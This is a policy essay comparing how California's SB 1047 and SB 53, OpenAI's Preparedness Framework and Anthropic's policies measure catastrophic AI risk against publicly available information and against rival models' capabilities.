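Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The first, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that developers needed safety protocols but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025).

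The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a "covered model" or a modified copy of one. A model was generally covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million.

The second bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", but it does not forbid anyone to release a model. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident involving a developer's model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, for example if the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law's text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy,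 excludes risks from information that is otherwise "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The information must be available from a source other than a "foundation model", a term that covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot, however small.

| Choice | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get the information? | An ordinary person, reasonably easily | The public, with no particular person in mind |
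| In what form? | Not stated | A substantially similar one |
| Do other AI models count as sources? | Yes, except covered models and their modified copies | No, if they are foundation models |
| At what date? | Not stated | Not stated |

The two bills treat friction differently. SB 1047's exclusion depended on who could get the information, so it would not have covered a report that only specialists know how to find. The test in SB 53 is the form of the public version, so a report in an obscure archive might qualify if anyone may walk in and read it, even though hardly anyone would.

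The ordinary-person test is hard to apply because "accessible" can be read in two ways. Suppose an ordinary person can open a technical paper but can't understand its jargon. If "accessible" means that she can open the paper, the exclusion covers a chatbot's explanation of it. If it means that she can use what the paper says, the exclusion might not cover the explanation, because the chatbot supplied the understanding she lacked. Under SB 1047, she didn't need to know the information already, only to be able to get it. Smaller models also counted as sources under the bill, so anything a free small model could explain to her was arguably accessible too.

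Even where the exclusion did not apply, a developer would have had a second defence, because a critical harm had to be one that the model caused or "materially enabled". If the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert to explain the same paper, the developer could have argued that the chatbot made no material difference.

The rule on sources matters most as models spread. A free model that cost $90 million to train might correct a dangerous procedure for anyone who asks. SB 1047 would have let every larger company cite that model and treat the same correction as public, but SB 53 does not. This prevents the spiral described earlier, in which each company uses another's help to justify its own.

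SB 53 leaves a gap for chatbot answers that someone posts on a website, because the website is literally a source other than a foundation model. A judge might consider where the text originally came from, but a few years later it may be impossible to tell who or what wrote it.

The exclusion entered SB 53 late. The July analysis summarizes the bill's definitions without mentioning anything like it. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it in a new analysis among the changes that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The committee describes the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a public source. The law's phrase, "substantially similar", is a little looser, so it lets companies leave out more.

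Another September change removed smaller models from the bill, so their developers now have no duties under it. Even so, no one else can count their models as public sources. This makes sense if legislators thought small models were too minor to regulate but were numerous enough to matter, though the committee does not give this reason.

### A translation, a summary, a correction and a ranking

The following four examples of what a model might produce from public material illustrate what SB 53's exclusion covers. We assume that each is dangerous enough to create a catastrophic risk if the exclusion doesn't apply. Most documents, including all pump manuals, aren't that dangerous, so the question of whether the exclusion covers them doesn't arise.

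The translation is the hardest case to decide. Suppose the German original is on a public website and no English version exists. The company can argue that the translation has the same facts in the same order. It might add that American copyright law, where courts also ask whether two works are "substantially similar", doesn't let people publish a translated novel without permission. But copyright law protects the author, while SB 53 is meant to protect the public, and language is the most important part of a document's form to someone who reads no German. The company's case is stronger if an old-fashioned translation program can produce a good English version in a minute, since such a program is probably too specialized to be a foundation model, and weaker if only other chatbots can translate the document.

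A two-page summary of 600 public pages probably falls outside the exclusion, even though the company could trace every sentence to a page that anyone can read. If it were enough for each fact to be public somewhere, the phrase "substantially similar form" would be redundant, and judges usually try to give each phrase in a law some effect. A text 300 times as long, scattered over many documents, is unlikely to count as a substantially similar form. The government's rule on classified compilations is based on much the same idea. If somebody has already published a short review article that covers the same points, the exclusion would apply, and the summary would add little anyway.

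When a model corrects a public procedure, the result depends on where the right number can be found. The exclusion is about information, so if the number appears nowhere in public, the company should lose because the model has supplied information that nobody could otherwise get. This holds even if the model changed only one number in a 2,000-word procedure and left the text almost identical to the public version.

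The company seems less likely to lose if the right number is public but hard to recognize. In the earlier bread example, one website in 20 had the correct quantity, so the correct recipe was already public in a nearly identical form. The exclusion would therefore seem to cover the correction, even though it raised the baker's chance of a good loaf by 71 percentage points.

A ranked list may contain only names that are already public. If a government agency has published the same ranking, the exclusion clearly applies. If the model has ranked the names by what one person could manage with his own budget and skills, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the order is new and is what he was missing. The company might reply that an order is not "information", but few people would accept that about a list of the ten best ways to do something.

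So the exclusion only roughly follows uplift, and it can err in either direction. It seems to cover the bread correction, even though that correction helps enormously. It doesn't cover an answer that appears on no website but that ten free chatbots would give word for word, although one company's refusal to give it would stop almost nobody.

### Teachers, tutors and the lack of rulings

The best argument for this kind of exclusion is that we normally admire people who make difficult subjects clear. A biologist may teach thousands of students through online lectures, and we don't blame her if one of them later uses what he learned to hurt people. It would be odd to hold a company responsible because its chatbot explains the same material equally well.

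Comparing a chatbot to a lecturer works for general explanations, but a chatbot can also answer questions about one person's project. If a private tutor had helped a student plan an attack step by step, the police would want to question the tutor, even if every fact was also in the lectures.

SB 53's wording gives some support to this distinction. It excludes risks from "information" that a model outputs, but the first danger it lists is "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. A developer could argue that a chatbot's assistance consists entirely of information. That is true when the chatbot recites a textbook, but less convincing when it works out why a user's own experiment failed, because no public source contains that diagnosis.

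No court or regulator appears to have decided any of these questions. SB 1047 never took effect. Under SB 53, developers first apply the exclusion when they decide which risks to assess. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but those reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's duty to publish anonymized summaries begins on January 1, 2027. A developer could therefore already have relied on the exclusion without the public knowing.

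The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definition of "frontier model" and the two definitions that determine which developers the law applies to. That duty doesn't cover "catastrophic risk", so nobody has to review the exclusion as the technology changes. The stakes for a company are modest, since the September analysis gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

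### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

Unlike both California bills, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a date for its baseline. The framework is the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

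OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so a 2021 baseline excludes chatbots from the comparison. That baseline includes search engines, online videos and free translation programs, but no tool that can summarize 600 pages on request. By this measure, a German translation may add little, while a good summary may add a lot. This fits poorly with OpenAI's rule on text that users supply, which permits both partly because simpler tools exist.

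OpenAI also limits its framework to dangers that are "net new". An outcome is net new if people can't already bring it about with existing tools and without advanced AI. The comparison covers scale, cost and the kind of person involved. If ten experts could bring about an outcome for $1 million in 2021, and a model lets one beginner do it for $1,000, the outcome is net new even if every fact was public. This test accounts for practical availability, and SB 53 has no equivalent. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria.

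Nuclear weapons are the framework's clearest example of the difference between public facts and a usable result. OpenAI notes that basic information on their design is public, but building one takes substantial classified knowledge, as well as nuclear material and specialized equipment that are hard to get. It lists nuclear weapons as a subject for further research and tracks them less closely than biological weapons.

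The same document uses other baselines for other dangers. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its models with what its researchers could do in 2024. For cyberattacks, it asks whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks", with no date. The highest threshold for cyberattacks barely needs a baseline, because it describes what the model can do by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached this threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

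An absolute threshold like this avoids any argument about what was available in 2021, but it doesn't measure how much a model adds. If five other companies release models as capable as Astra, all six models will cross the threshold, even though an attacker who can't get one will use another.

A baseline fixed at a past date is also hard to test against. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with students and biologists compared the model with "existing resources (i.e., the internet)" at the time of the trial. A researcher who wants a 2021 comparison group today has to block chatbots and the AI answers in search results, and participants will still find web pages that AI has written or improved since 2021. To exclude those pages, she would need an archived copy of the web and a search engine that works on it.

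OpenAI may not keep 2021 as its baseline. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra on September 1.

Anthropic has also been changing its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The argument that information is already available has little force here, because there is no public procedure for a weapon that nobody has made. It matters far more for known weapons, where the company has to decide what a person could have done with a library and a search engine. In its 2025 planning trial, Anthropic compared Claude with basic internet resources, a baseline closer to the sources SB 53 chose than to rival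 chatbots.

### What a rival's release changes

OpenAI's framework keeps the baseline for measuring a model fixed at 2021, but the safeguards the company requires can change. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

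Under the last condition, OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a lot. If they stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 30%, OpenAI could go down to 40% and still be more protective. The harm depends on how many dangerous people would otherwise have stayed with ChatGPT. The drop would do no harm if all of them had already moved to the rival, but it could do a lot if half were lazy or had never heard of the rival. So nearly all the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which is also the hardest to measure.

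Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) likewise has an appendix of commitments that concern competitors. A company that ignores other chatbots will refuse help that people can get elsewhere in a minute, but if it always matches the least careful competitor, it lets that competitor set the standard for everyone.

This kind of comparison is usually called marginal risk. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors applied it to open models, which anyone can download and modify. They asked how much risk these models add beyond what people could already do with existing technology, such as a search engine. This was a useful correction to studies that got an alarming answer from a chatbot without checking whether the same answer was in a library. It is also the most careful form of the availability argument, because it requires anyone who claims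 that something adds nothing to specify what they are comparing it with.

### Five small steps

A baseline that includes other AI models has a weakness that shows up only over several releases. If a malicious beginner has a 5% chance of success with the best model available today, and each of the next five releases adds two percentage points, the chance rises to 15%, even though each release adds only two points when compared with the one before it.

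| Model | Chance of success | Added since the previous model | Added since today's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 5% | | |
| First release | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| Second release | 9% | 2 | 4 |
| Third release | 11% | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth release | 13% | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth release | 15% | 2 | 10 |

A company might require strong safeguards for any model that raises a malicious user's chance of success by at least five percentage points. If each release adds two points, the company will never require them when it compares each release with the previous one, but will require them from the third release on if it always compares with today's model. If 100 malicious people try each year, the fifth release will lead to about ten more successes a year than today's model, even though no release added more than two points over the one before it.

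The frozen baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose the fifth release is free to download and has no safeguards, and another company then finishes a model of the same ability. Measured against today's model, the new model adds ten points. But a beginner who can't use it will download the fifth release instead and have the same 15% chance. Strict safeguards on the new model would prevent almost no harm, while its honest users would have to put up with refusals. The problem gets worse every year. By 2036, a model that runs on a cheap phone may far exceed a threshold based on a 2021 baseline. If every model crosses the threshold, it no longer helps identify which ones need special care.

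Each comparison suits a different decision. A health ministry preparing for attacks needs to know how much the danger has grown in total, so it should use the frozen baseline and count all ten points. A company deciding about a single release needs to know what that release will change, which is two points if the earlier models will stay in use either way.

That last condition often fails. A company that keeps its models on its own computers can withdraw an old one or give it stricter safeguards. If one company made all five releases and runs them itself, its decision covers the earlier models too, so they don't belong in the baseline. It shouldn't be able to describe the fifth release as a small step from the fourth when it could also have fixed the fourth. Adding safeguards to every model released after today's could remove up to ten points, assuming users can't get the same help elsewhere.

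Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. Later developers therefore have good reason to include it in the baseline. The open model's own developer also has good reason to be careful, because even a two-point increase will be part of everyone else's baseline from then on. SB 53 treats open and closed models alike, since neither can count as a public source. This rule works well to stop companies from excusing one another, but each capable model that people can download will make it a less accurate measure of what a refusal would prevent.
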